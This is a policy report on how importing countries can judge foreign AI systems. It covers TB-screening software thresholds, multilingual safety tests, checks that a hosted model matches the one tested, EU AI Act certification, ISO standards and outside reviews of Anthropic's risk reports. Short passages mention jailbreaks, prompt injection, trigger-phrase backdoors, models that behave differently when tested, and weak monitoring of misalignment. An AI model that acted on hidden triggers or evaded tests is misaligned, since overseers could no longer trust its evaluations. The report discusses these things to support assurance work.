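TB software has the same problem, and more researchers have studied it there. In the evaluations WHO reviewed, the accuracy of the same product at the same threshold varied substantially between settings. People who come to a clinic are sicker than people screened in a van. TB is often harder to see on an X-ray in people with HIV, and old scars and other lung diseases can look like TB. WHO therefore advises calibrating the threshold for each setting and population. In a calibration study, everyone gets both an X-ray and a sputum test, whatever score the software gives. The programme then works out how many cases it would find and how many sputum tests it would need at each threshold.

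In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (2025), Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues report screening 52,835 people in Uganda with version 3.2 of Qure.ai's qXR software. At the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 0.5, the software found an estimated 79.1% of the people with TB and correctly cleared 94.8% of the others. Finding about 90% of those with TB required lowering the threshold to 0.1, which reduced the share correctly cleared to 83.6%. The paper cites a South African survey in which the threshold for finding 90% was 0.18, although scores from different products aren't comparable.

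The researchers didn't ask for sputum from the roughly 83% of participants who scored below 0.1, so these estimates depend on an assumption that 0.1% of this group had TB. That would be about 44 people, compared with the 382 cases the sputum tests found. If the true share was 0.3%, the estimated national prevalence, the group would include about 132 cases, and the software would find only 65.6% of all cases at a threshold of 0.5 and 74.5% at 0.1. A hospital that tests only the people its software flags also doesn't know how many cases the software misses.

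*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Yonally Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method. Médecins Sans Frontières was screening people for tuberculosis in Tondo, a district of Manila, where its radiologists had sent 35% of people for a sputum test. The team ran 641 old X-rays through the Dutch product CAD4TB to find the threshold score that would refer the same share. It was about 27, but they started with 25 to miss fewer cases.

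The laboratory could handle about 30 of these referrals a day, and the truck screened up to 87 people, so the programme couldn't refer more than about 35%. After two weeks at a threshold of 25, the software was referring 37.5%, so the team raised it to 28. Eight months later they raised it to 32, and referrals fell from 32.6% to 24.7%. The share of referred people who had TB rose from 15.2% to 17.4%, but the share of everyone screened who got a TB diagnosis fell from 4.9% to 4.2%. The higher threshold may have missed people, or the truck may just have visited different neighbourhoods. The team can't tell, because people below the threshold gave sputum only if they had symptoms or a radiologist referred them. The method was cheap and kept the laboratory running, but it didn't measure how many cases the software missed.

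A programme could also set different thresholds for different groups. In Uganda, a 2% chance of a positive sputum test corresponded to a score of 0.47 for men under 40 and 0.89 for women over 40. But separate thresholds by age and sex raised the share of cases found only from 75.0% to 76.9%, with about the same number of unnecessary tests.

### Testing language models in local languages

A sputum test can show whether a TB reader was right. With a language model, someone has to judge the answers, and both the answers and the judging may be worse in languages with less training data.

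In *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government institutes, reports on a joint exercise led by Singapore, Japan and Britain. The exercise examined whether results change with the language of the test and how AI graders compare with human ones. Participants put more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safety rules). The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the reliability of the AI graders.

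Both models are now long out of date, so the particular gaps may have closed. But a Kenyan ministry shouldn't treat an English safety score as evidence about Kiswahili, or trust an AI grader in Kiswahili until local speakers have checked a sample of its verdicts. In its next exercise, described in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the network tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The exercise was mainly a study of how to run such tests, so it is of limited use for comparing languages.

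An importer can translate an existing test into a new language, but the translation keeps the original's subject matter and may leave out what local users ask about. *IrokoBench* (Adelani et al., 2024) translated questions on mathematics, logical inference and general knowledge into more than a dozen African languages, and the models of the time did much worse in them than in English or French. For OpenAI's *IndQA* (2025), 261 experts wrote 2,278 questions about Indian culture and daily life in 12 languages. OpenAI kept only questions that most of its best models had failed, so this is another enriched sample. It is good for comparing models, but a score of 40% wouldn't mean that a model fails 60% of ordinary questions from Indian users.

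Testers also need to examine the whole system. Eticas assessed a farming advice platform, used in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar, in which a language model answers questions using retrieved documents. The team behind it had carefully checked its answers to prepared questions, but there were two gaps that better questions wouldn't have revealed. The team had no organised defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a text it reads, and no plan for incidents involving the AI.

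### What testing costs

For TB software, most of the extra cost comes from the sputum tests. A test cartridge costs public programmes in poorer countries about $8, so cartridges for 13,900 people would cost about $111,000, before paying for staff, X-rays or transport. Cartridges for an enriched sample of 278 would cost about $2,200, or less if the hospital already has the results on file. In Manila, the project bought two more testing machines and hired two technicians to expand the laboratory's capacity.

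Suppose a ministry gives two language models 6,000 prompts each. If each answer has 500 tokens (word fragments) and the provider charges $10 per million tokens, the 12,000 answers cost $60. At two minutes per answer, a person would take 400 hours to grade them. AI graders greatly reduce this time, but the ministry still has to pay people to check the graders and the translations.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from France's evaluation institute on testing with a tight budget. Evaluators should first identify the decision the test will inform and the results that would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper only if these find something. A hospital that would reject any TB software finding fewer than 70% of cases doesn't need 139 cases to turn down a product that finds 10 out of 30.

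### Is the running model the one that was tested?

If the importer has downloaded the weights and the assessor published a hash of the file it tested, the importer can check in minutes whether the two files are the same. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file, and changing even one weight produces a completely different hash. A match covers only that file. The operating threshold, the safety filters and the standing instructions given to a chatbot are usually stored elsewhere, and each can change how the system behaves. If the provider runs the model on its own servers, the importer can't calculate the hash itself or verify one that the provider sends.

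*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a statistical alternative for hosted language models. The tester sends the same prompts several times to the hosted service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the answers are within each batch and between the two. If the same model produced both batches, answers should be about as similar between batches as within them. To find out how large a gap could arise by chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the batches many times and measures again. The researchers tried this on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. The 11 were not necessarily worse, because companies often compress models to save money, sometimes with little loss of quality.

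Cai and colleagues showed in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that tests based on text alone work poorly when the change is slight or when the provider swaps models for only some queries. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) requests a single token and compares the probabilities the model assigned to the possible tokens. It is cheap and detects very small changes, but it works only if the provider reveals those probabilities.

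All of these methods need something to compare with. For a closed model, an importer usually has only the answers it saved earlier. Those can show that the service has changed since then, but not that it was ever the model an assessor abroad tested. To check that, the importer would need the assessor's prompts, answers and settings. In its July 2026 guidance on automated tests, the network asks evaluators to record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods, according to the summary in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*.

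For TB software, the hospital can keep a fixed set of X-rays and run them again after every update, or every month if the software runs in the cloud. In *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products*, the average CAD4TB score fell by 15 points between versions 6 and 7, a change the hospital would easily detect with a small set of saved images. The set should include people with and without confirmed TB so that the hospital can also choose the threshold after an update. Lunit's update led to extra sputum tests at the old threshold, but an update can also cause missed cases. In *CAD4TB software updates*, a threshold of 40 found 79.8% of cases with version 5 but only 66.7% with version 7, which needed a threshold of 20 to find about 80%.

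Buyers can avoid unexpected changes by having the provider keep them on a fixed version and announce updates in advance. This only postpones retesting, because providers eventually stop supporting old versions.

### Questions a local test cannot answer

A local test is usually too small to detect rare failures or rule them out. If a system makes no serious error in 300 trials, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 1%, with 95% confidence. (The rule of thumb for this upper limit is three divided by the number of trials.) Ruling out an error that occurs once in 100,000 uses would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, and only monitoring in actual use can cover that many.

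Statistics help even less with hidden behaviour. Someone could train a model to misbehave only when its input contains a particular phrase, and tests without that phrase would not reveal the problem. Advanced language models can also sometimes detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Access to the weights makes such behaviour easier to look for, but no current method can prove that it is absent.

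Accuracy tests also can't show whether TB software gets more people treated. That would require comparing districts that use it with districts that don't. For the farming platform in Kenya and Bihar, Eticas asked who is responsible for harm after a farmer follows the advice, when several organisations supply the data, the model and the service. It said no model benchmark can answer that question.

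## What does a foreign certificate or evaluation show about an AI system?

A foreign assessor can sometimes examine things that a local test can't reveal, such as the training data or how a company handles updates. Whether it did so depends on the procedure it followed. The EU's AI Act sets out several procedures in detail, and for most of the uses it classes as high-risk, no outside assessor takes part.

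### Three routes through the EU AI Act

The Act requires a conformity assessment only for high-risk systems. Some of these serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, grading students or assessing welfare claims. The others are products, or safety components of products, for which EU product law already requires a third-party assessment, as it does for many medical devices. *How to prepare for the EU AI Act's conformity assessments* (2025), from the English accountancy institute ICAEW, lists what the assessment must cover: risk management, data governance, documentation, human oversight, cyber security, accuracy, robustness and quality management.

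**Internal control (Annex VI).** The provider carries out the whole assessment itself. It checks that its quality management system (its written rules for designing, testing, changing and monitoring the product) meets the Act's requirements. It also compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements and confirms that the design process and the plan for monitoring after sale match the documentation. Then it signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the system and registers the system in an EU database.

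**Assessment by a notified body (Annex VII).** This has more steps:

1. The provider applies to a notified body and submits its quality management system and the system's technical documentation.
2. The notified body assesses the quality management system, including the plan for monitoring after sale.
3. It examines the technical documentation. Where necessary, it can see the training and test data, ask for more tests, and run its own if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can examine the trained model itself only after other ways of checking have proved insufficient.
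4. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that lasts at most four years for an Annex III system.
5. It keeps auditing the provider, with extra tests where needed, and the provider needs its approval for changes that could affect compliance or the intended purpose.

**Other product laws.** A provider whose AI is part of a regulated product follows the procedure in that product's law, and the assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements. Most of these laws take their procedures from eight standard modules, labelled A to H. In module B, for example, a notified body examines the design of a product type, while in module H it audits the manufacturer's quality system. Medical devices have their own versions of these modules.

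Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, mapped the systems to the routes as they stood before the Act's amendment in July 2026:

| System | Route | Outside assessor? |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, where the provider fully applies harmonised standards | Annex VI or VII | Only if the provider chooses Annex VII |
| Biometrics, otherwise | Annex VII | Yes |
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, justice | Annex VI | No |
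| High-risk AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and similar products | The product's own law | Usually |
| AI in vehicles | None under the AI Act yet | Depends on vehicle law |

The 2024 text of Annex III lists 25 uses in eight areas. Internal control is the only route for 22 of them, and the other three are biometric. Once harmonised standards for biometrics exist, a provider that fully applies them can choose internal control for those three, so the Act may eventually not require an outside assessor for any of the 25.

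If a ministry buys a European system for ranking welfare claims, for example, the CE mark on it would be the provider's own statement, however official it looks. The quickest way to check whether a notified body took part is to look for its four-digit number next to the mark. If there is no number, no notified body was responsible for the assessment.

### What applies now

No high-risk system has to go through these procedures yet. The July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

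Late standards were one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). In October 2026 they published one harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, and were still working on the rest. Only harmonised standards create a legal presumption that a system complies.

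The rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but member states have been slow to set up the authorities needed to apply them. Germany's implementing law passed the upper house of parliament only in July 2026, according to *KI-MIG*, a statement from the TÜV-Verband, the association of German inspection companies. The law doesn't yet require an "AI Act certificate", so a buyer who is offered one in 2026 should look up the issuer in NANDO, the Commission's public database of the bodies designated under each EU law and the products each may assess. Many such documents will turn out to be private certificates or certificates under an older product law.

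### Do product procedures suit AI?

Jacobs and colleagues argue that the borrowed product procedures often fit AI badly, starting with which systems count as high-risk under the AI Act. If a product's own law doesn't require a third-party assessment, the AI inside it is not high-risk, even if adding AI has made the product more dangerous. Most of those laws predate the Act, and few of their drafters had AI in mind.

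The worst case is custom-made medical devices, most of which European device law exempts from third-party assessment, including some in its highest risk class. Software made for a particular patient might therefore not count as high-risk AI, even if it informs a decision that may kill that patient. Jacobs and colleagues think the lawmakers probably didn't intend this.

They also object to what the assessors examine. Under some combinations of modules, a notified body approves a product type without ever auditing the provider's quality system or monitoring plan. That may be enough for a gas boiler, whose design stays the same, but an AI system can get worse as its users or data change, so an assessor also needs to know whether the provider would notice and what it would do. The Commission's proposal for the amendment would have added an audit of the quality system to the product route. But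 it also dropped the clause that has the assessor examine the AI's documentation, so under module H an assessor could have approved the provider's procedures without testing the system.

The Commission borrowed the product procedures mainly to spare manufacturers two assessments of the same product, an aim it had set out in a 2020 white paper. A shared legal framework also makes the two sets of rules easier to combine. Jacobs and colleagues accept that EU guidance tells lawmakers to choose the least burdensome suitable procedure. They find the competence requirements for assessors mostly adequate, even where the procedure is inadequate.

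Their case is strongest on updates. Part of it depends on systems that keep learning in use, whereas the TB software in the earlier sections changes only when the maker releases a new version. Even so, Lunit's update caused trouble at the old threshold. A one-off examination of the older version could not have prevented that, but an audit of how Lunit tests and announces new versions might have.

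### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

Outside Europe, a supplier is likely to offer a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems. An AI management system is an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing, supplying or using AI. To get a certificate, the organisation decides which activities to include, assesses their risks and effects on people, chooses controls from a list in the standard or justifies leaving them out, and audits itself. An outside auditor then reads the documents, interviews staff and samples the records. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

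Suppose the maker of a TB reader has this certificate. The auditor may have asked whether the company has a procedure for testing new versions on different groups of patients, and looked at records of recent tests. But the standard doesn't set a minimum share of TB cases the software must find, and the auditor doesn't test the software on any X-rays. Companies with identical certificates could therefore make a good TB reader or a poor one. Jacobs and colleagues note that accreditation for auditing management systems does not, by itself, make a body competent to assess a technical system.

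A certificate may also cover less than a buyer assumes, such as only one office or one product line. The standard applies to organisations that only use AI as well, so a certificate may cover a supplier's internal use of AI and none of the products it sells. A certificate does not create a presumption of compliance with the EU's AI Act.

A foreign certificate still has some value to an importer. A hospital can measure a system's accuracy on its own patients, but it can't see how a company abroad records complaints or decides that an update is ready. An audit can check those procedures, provided its scope includes the product.

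### Who certifies the assurers?

A roadmap from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology compared three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying or registering the people who do the work, certifying their methods, and accrediting their firms. The department valued the sector at about £1 billion in 2024 and thought it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035, although independent third-party firms make up a fairly small part of it.

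In its roadmap, the British government preferred to start with professional certification. It would bring together a group to write a voluntary code of ethics and then a skills framework, as steps towards a certification scheme. It considered it too early to certify methods or accredit firms, because the standards needed for either were not mature enough. This order is sensible, because an accreditation body can't confirm that a firm tests AI properly until somebody has settled what proper testing is. But it also means that a British assurance firm's report carries no official confirmation of the firm's competence in AI, so an importer has to judge the firm by its past work. The government that published the roadmap left office in 2026.

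### General-purpose models and their reviewers

The Act's three routes don't cover general-purpose models themselves. The Commission has not asked for harmonised standards for them and points developers to a code of practice instead. The duties can also be unclear for systems built on these models. A lawyer on the panel ICAEW reported on asked whether a business that uses ChatGPT to sort job applications takes on all the high-risk requirements, and who would be responsible.

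An importer therefore depends mostly on developers' own reports and on reviews by outsiders whom the developers let in. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August by the American company that makes the Claude models, covers three kinds of catastrophe: harm from models that act against people's intentions, AI that automates AI research, and chemical or biological weapons. On the first, it builds an argument from eight claims and lists that argument's weaknesses, such as that models might have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. The report covers models that existed on 15 July 2026, so it omits the later Claude Opus 5.

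In October, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced models, published its assessment of the first part as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

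Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

An importer who saw only the headline, that an outside reviewer agreed the risk was low, would not learn that this conclusion rested on the model's limited abilities. It therefore doesn't carry over to a more capable model, even if the company's safeguards stay the same. The importer would also not learn that Jurkovic and colleagues had read examples missing from the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A ministry abroad has only the public version,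 so it would probably have rated the monitoring too highly.

More access has not solved this problem. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to get employee-like access. The company said it was doing this because it can't publish information that would help malicious people or competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. This November assessment went deeper than the thin October review, but readers have to take much of it on trust, whereas they could see nearly all of the earlier one.

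That makes METR's independence important. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, its access and authority depend on Anthropic's consent, and some of its staff, by METR's own account, have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to step aside.

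METR's record still gives some reason to trust its judgement. METR (2026) found in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Evaluators who only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish either finding. But Gyges is right about authority, since METR can't stop a release or insist on access.

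Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Even an assessor with full access and complete independence would therefore have to rely heavily on judgement.

Outside reviews also tend to be narrow. Before Claude Mythos 5.1 was released, METR (2026) assessed only its ability to do AI research. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four developers, but dealt with AI agents that the companies use internally.

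A farming ministry that wants a chatbot can use these documents to rule a model out or to identify dangers to ask the supplier about. The documents can't establish that the chatbot gives correct advice on maize in Kiswahili. The documentation that developers write for companies building on their models is more useful for this. EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to describe their models' capabilities and limits in it, and a buyer elsewhere can ask for the same document.

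### Reading one certificate

Suppose the hospital from the first section is in Mozambique, where the official language is Portuguese, and wants to screen villagers from a van. A supplier's bid includes a European medical device certificate, the instructions for use and a summary of the clinical evidence. The details are invented, but this type of certificate is common.

| Item | In the supplier's papers | Does it carry over? |
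|---|---|---|
| Scope | Quality system for image-analysis software, class IIb | Yes, as evidence about the company |
| Version | None on the certificate; 4.1 in the evidence, 4.3 in the bid | Only if the supplier can account for the changes |
| Intended purpose | Clinic patients aged 15 or over with symptoms | No, the van also screens people without symptoms |
| Test population | 2,000 patients in Germany, Italy and South Korea, 200 of them with TB | Not without a local test |
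| Language | English and German | No |
| Date | March 2025 to March 2030 | Yes, for the version assessed |
| Assessor | A notified body, with its number | Its competence does, its legal authority doesn't |

The *scope* needs the closest reading. For class IIb devices of this kind, the notified body audits the quality system and examines the technical documentation of at least one representative device in each group of similar devices. It may have examined another product from the same company, so the hospital should ask whether it examined this one.

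A certificate for a quality system normally has no version number. The supplier should be able to list every change between 4.1 and 4.3, say which of them the notified body reviewed, and give test results for the version it is offering.

The *intended purpose* and *test population* are the parts of the certificate that are least useful in Mozambique. The software will probably miss a larger share of cases in the van, where TB tends to be less advanced than in a clinic. The test population may also have included few people with HIV. If 3% of the 200 TB patients in the evidence had HIV, that is six people. Even if the software found all six, its true miss rate for people with both conditions could be as high as 39%, with 95% confidence. In a district where a quarter of TB patients have HIV, the hospital would know almost nothing about how the software performs for that quarter.

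Language has little effect on how software reads an X-ray, but nurses who can't understand the instructions may use the wrong threshold or ignore a warning about blurred images. For a chatbot, language would count as part of the test population.

The date on a certificate is when the notified body made its decision, and the studies behind that decision may be several years older. A certificate from 2025 also predates the AI Act's rules for medical devices, so it confirms compliance only with device law.

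The hospital can look up the assessor in NANDO and confirm that its designation covers this kind of software. That designation has legal force in the EU, but Mozambique would have to decide whether to accept it. The EU likewise lets assessors from other countries do a notified body's work only if it has an agreement with their country, according to *Article 39* in the European Commission's AI Act Explorer. If the notified body later suspends the certificate, it has no duty to tell a hospital in Mozambique. The hospital can check for a suspension in EUDAMED, the EU's medical device database, before it signs the contract and before each renewal.

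## Who writes the technical standards, and who can read and use them?

Experts from fairly few countries write most AI standards, although many more countries have a vote. Two committees matter most to importers. SC 42 is the joint AI committee of ISO and its sister body, IEC. JTC 21 is the AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and it writes the harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act.

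### From proposal to published standard

Countries join SC 42 through their national standards bodies, either as full ("participating") members or as observers. A standard then goes through these steps:

1. A member or working group proposes a project, with an outline and a named project editor who will look after the text. Members vote on it for twelve weeks, and at least five full members have to promise experts.
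2. A working group writes the draft.
3. Full members send comments, which the editor and the group work through.
4. National bodies vote on the near-final draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's full members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count, and neither do votes against that come without technical reasons.
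5. ISO and IEC publish the standard, often about three years after the project began.

JTC 21 works in a similar way, but its voting members are the national bodies of 34 European countries. Other countries can influence it only indirectly, mainly through SC 42. The two committees cooperate under the Vienna Agreement, which lets ISO and CEN develop texts together, and SC 42 has a special group for this (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). But JTC 21 wrote its own standard on quality management instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001, so even a country that is active in SC 42 may have European suppliers that follow a different standard.

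These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The EU uses a softer method, in which the Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard, checks the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider can choose not to follow the standard, but must then prove compliance in some other way.

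An importing country that cites a standard in its law has to decide whether to name a particular edition. If the law doesn't name one, a later vote in SC 42 can change what the law requires without any decision by the country's parliament. Naming an edition prevents this, but the legal requirement then gets out of date when the standard is revised.

### Members, chairs and editors

ISO has 174 national members, and only the full members vote. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists 49 full members and 26 observers on the AI committee, so about 100 of ISO's members do not belong to it. About a third of the committee's 75 members are developing countries.

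In principle, that third could block a draft. If developing countries also make up a third of the 49 full members, they have 16 votes, and 13 votes against are enough to stop a draft when only full members vote. But blocking a draft doesn't produce a better one, and each country that votes against needs someone who can write technical reasons for its objection.

The people with the most influence over the wording are the convenors, who run the working groups, and the project editors. The business plan lists the convenors, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) names 27 editors whom the committee reappointed and six whom it nominated for new projects. By region, they came from:

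| Role | Total | Africa | Latin America | Asia | Europe, North America and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenors, 2025 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Editors reappointed, October 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 16 |
| Editors nominated for new projects, October 2024 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The African convenor is a South African who helps run the language processing group on behalf of ISO's language committee. The chair and the committee manager are both from the United States. Ireland has only about five million people but holds three of the 15 convenor posts, so small countries can lead groups too.

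Seven of Asia's 11 reappointed editors came from Japan and South Korea, so Asia's total overstates how well importing countries are represented. India is the main exception, with three of the six editors nominated for new projects. The United States objected to all three projects with Indian nominees, and Australia, Britain and Germany also objected to the one on the quality of data that generative AI produces. SC 42 launched the ballots anyway, and a year later its business plan listed that subject among its new areas of work. Brazil abstained on all six proposals.

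The United States Studies Centre's *standards development organisations in an era of strategic competition* finds that China is now the most active participant across ISO and IEC. But in SC 42, their joint subcommittee on AI, China had only one convenor and two of the 27 reappointed editors.

### Who can send an expert

Neither ISO nor IEC pays the experts who write their standards, so an employer or government has to give them the time. The committee that prepares US positions for SC 42 includes IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Companies like these can make standards work part of an employee's job.

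Even India, with its large software industry, has struggled to keep experts active in writing AI standards. In 2024 the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) checked which of its experts were still active. Its *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* has 86 entries, with many people appearing more than once. BIS marked 33 entries "No further response" and proposed to remove those experts from the groups concerned unless they replied and started contributing. Several of those who replied worked for large companies, and an employee of Intel's Indian branch was editing a standard on testing AI, so counting editors by country reveals little about whose interests they know best.

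Smaller countries have far fewer people to spare. Rwanda would probably have to take one of its few language-model specialists off other work to comment on draft standards.

Remote meetings make it easier to take part, and half of the roughly 250 people who attend SC 42's plenaries do so online. But none of the nine plenaries held in person up to 2025 took place in Africa or Latin America. When New Delhi hosted the committee in 2025, over 350 experts from 70 countries took part, according to Construction World's *India Hosts ISO-IEC Meet, Pushes for Global AI Standards Leadership*. IEC also runs a mentoring programme for its 77 affiliates, the countries that are not yet members. In one partnership described in IEC's *Growing participation*, China mentors Saudi Arabia, which needs money less than many other countries do.

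Countries could take part in SC 42 more cheaply through a regional organisation. Outside organisations can join as liaisons, which lets them see drafts and contribute but not vote. ISO listed 29 liaisons in June 2026. About ten are European, including the European Commission, a trade union confederation and a medical technology association, but none represents Africa, Latin America or Asia. One expert paid by a regional body could follow the drafts for dozens of countries that can't each send someone.

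### Price, copyright, language and know-how

ISO's prices rise with the length of the document, and its main AI standards cost very roughly 130 to 230 Swiss francs each. A small assurance firm might want five:

- ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems
- ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment
- ISO/IEC 42006 on the bodies that certify management systems
- ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management
- ISO/IEC TS 12791 on unwanted bias

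At those prices, the set would cost about 650 to 1,150 francs, though national standards bodies also sell ISO's texts and may charge different prices. This is much less than the cost of a full local trial of TB software, but it is a lot for a student or a small charity. Standards also often refer to other standards, which the reader then has to buy too.

Copyright makes the price matter more, because a copy of a standard is normally licensed to one user. Without permission, a ministry can't put it on a shared drive, attach it to a public tender or publish its own translation. There are exceptions. In 2023, SC 42 supported a request to make ISO/IEC 22989, which defines the basic AI terms, free to read.

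ISO and IEC write their AI standards in English and sometimes publish them in French. Versions in other languages exist only if a national body pays for the translation. The hospital in Mozambique might be able to use a Portuguese text from Brazil or Portugal, but Kiswahili speakers have no large foreign market whose translations they could use. People with limited English also find it harder to comment on a draft before the vote, when their comments could still change it.

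Lack of know-how is probably the largest barrier, because money alone doesn't fix it quickly, and free copies of the standards would do little for a certifier with no one trained to use them. SC 42 had published 40 documents by September 2025 and had another 61 projects under way, so a newcomer first has to work out which ones apply. Dias reports that the people who would have to use ISO/IEC 42001 don't yet fully understand it. Choosing controls for AI risks is also hard for anyone who has never seen an AI system fail. The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 auditors came out only in July 2025, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard note that India's accreditation body has only recently begun to adapt its framework for this kind of certification.

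### The Public.Resource.Org judgment

In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' copyright and commercial interests, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

On 5 March 2024 the EU Court of Justice overturned that ruling. It reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people must be able to check what the law requires of a product. It therefore held that the public interest in disclosure overrode any commercial interests. The Court did not decide whether copyright protects the standards. It also did not order anyone to put every standard online, because the case was about requests for documents that the Commission holds.

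Standards bodies saw a threat to their income, and in late 2024 ISO and IEC sued the European Commission over its decision to release harmonised standards based on their international texts. The dispute affects AI because JTC 21 can adopt SC 42's standards as European ones. If the Commission released those texts for free, they would be harder to sell anywhere.

Importers gain less from the judgment than Europeans do. Only EU citizens, and people and organisations based in the EU, have a right of access to EU documents. The Commission may give documents to others, but the hospital in Mozambique has no right to them, even if the supplier's CE mark depends on the standard. The judgment also doesn't cover standards that no EU law cites, such as ISO/IEC 42001.

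Supporters of free access argue that people should be able to read the law that binds or protects them. Without seeing a requirement, a small company can't plan for it, and a patient's lawyer can't tell whether a provider broke it. The standards bodies answer that sales pay for the secretariats, editing and voting systems used to produce the standards. Without that income, they would have to raise membership fees, which could push out poorer countries that already find it hard to take part.

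The second argument has some merit, but it doesn't justify charging for everything. Sales don't pay the experts who write the drafts. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that also makes technical standards, lets anyone download most of its standards for free and gets much of its money from governments and member companies. A government that gives legal force to a standard could likewise pay for public access to it. Standards bodies could still sell the many texts that no law cites.

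### Common tests and local harms

A common standard saves buyers and sellers money. A provider can test once and use the same report in many markets, and a ministry can compare bids without inventing its own method. WTO rules also push governments towards international standards, as the next section explains. Dias adds that standards make results easier to compare and reproduce, and that competence requirements for assessors can improve their work.

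However, a test finds only the problems its designers thought of. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias in language models, gives the model a short scenario involving people from different groups and asks a question about them. Some scenarios don't include enough information to answer, so a model shows bias if it picks the person who fits a stereotype. Dias points out that the groups cover age, disability, gender, nationality, appearance, race, religion, social class and sexual orientation, but not caste. A model could get a perfect score, even on a Hindi translation of the test, and still assume that a person from a lower caste is dirty or dishonest.

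A research benchmark such as BBQ and an ISO standard can fail in different ways. ISO/IEC TS 12791 describes general methods for treating unwanted bias in systems that classify people or predict numbers. A provider can apply these methods to caste if someone tells it that caste matters. A team in California might follow every step for the groups it knows about and complete all the paperwork, but still produce a system that discriminates by caste in Bihar.

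Standards could combine common methods with local content. An international standard could require providers to identify the groups at risk in each country where they sell, and national bodies could publish lists of those groups along with test questions. Providers would not have to redesign their whole procedure for each market. The drawback is that somebody has to write and check the questions in every country, as evaluators found when they adapted the BBQ bias test for India.

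Dias also warns that standards for assessors can be too demanding. If auditors need an expensive foreign qualification to be certified, local people who know about caste or land disputes may lose the work to foreigners who don't.

The standards bodies have accepted part of this criticism. In their Seoul Statement of December 2025, ISO, IEC and ITU promised to "[a]ctively incorporate socio-technical dimensions in standards development", meaning how people and institutions use a system as well as how the technology performs. They also promised more attention to human rights, broader participation and help building skills.

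There is little sign of results so far. The counts of convenors and editors date from before the statement, so they are only a baseline. ISO's list of liaisons, from six months after the statement, still included no regional body from Africa, Latin America or Asia. Standards take about three years to write, so any effect on their content would be hard to see before 2028. But the standards bodies could pay for experts from poorer countries to join the drafting groups now.

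## How does mutual recognition work, and could it cover AI?

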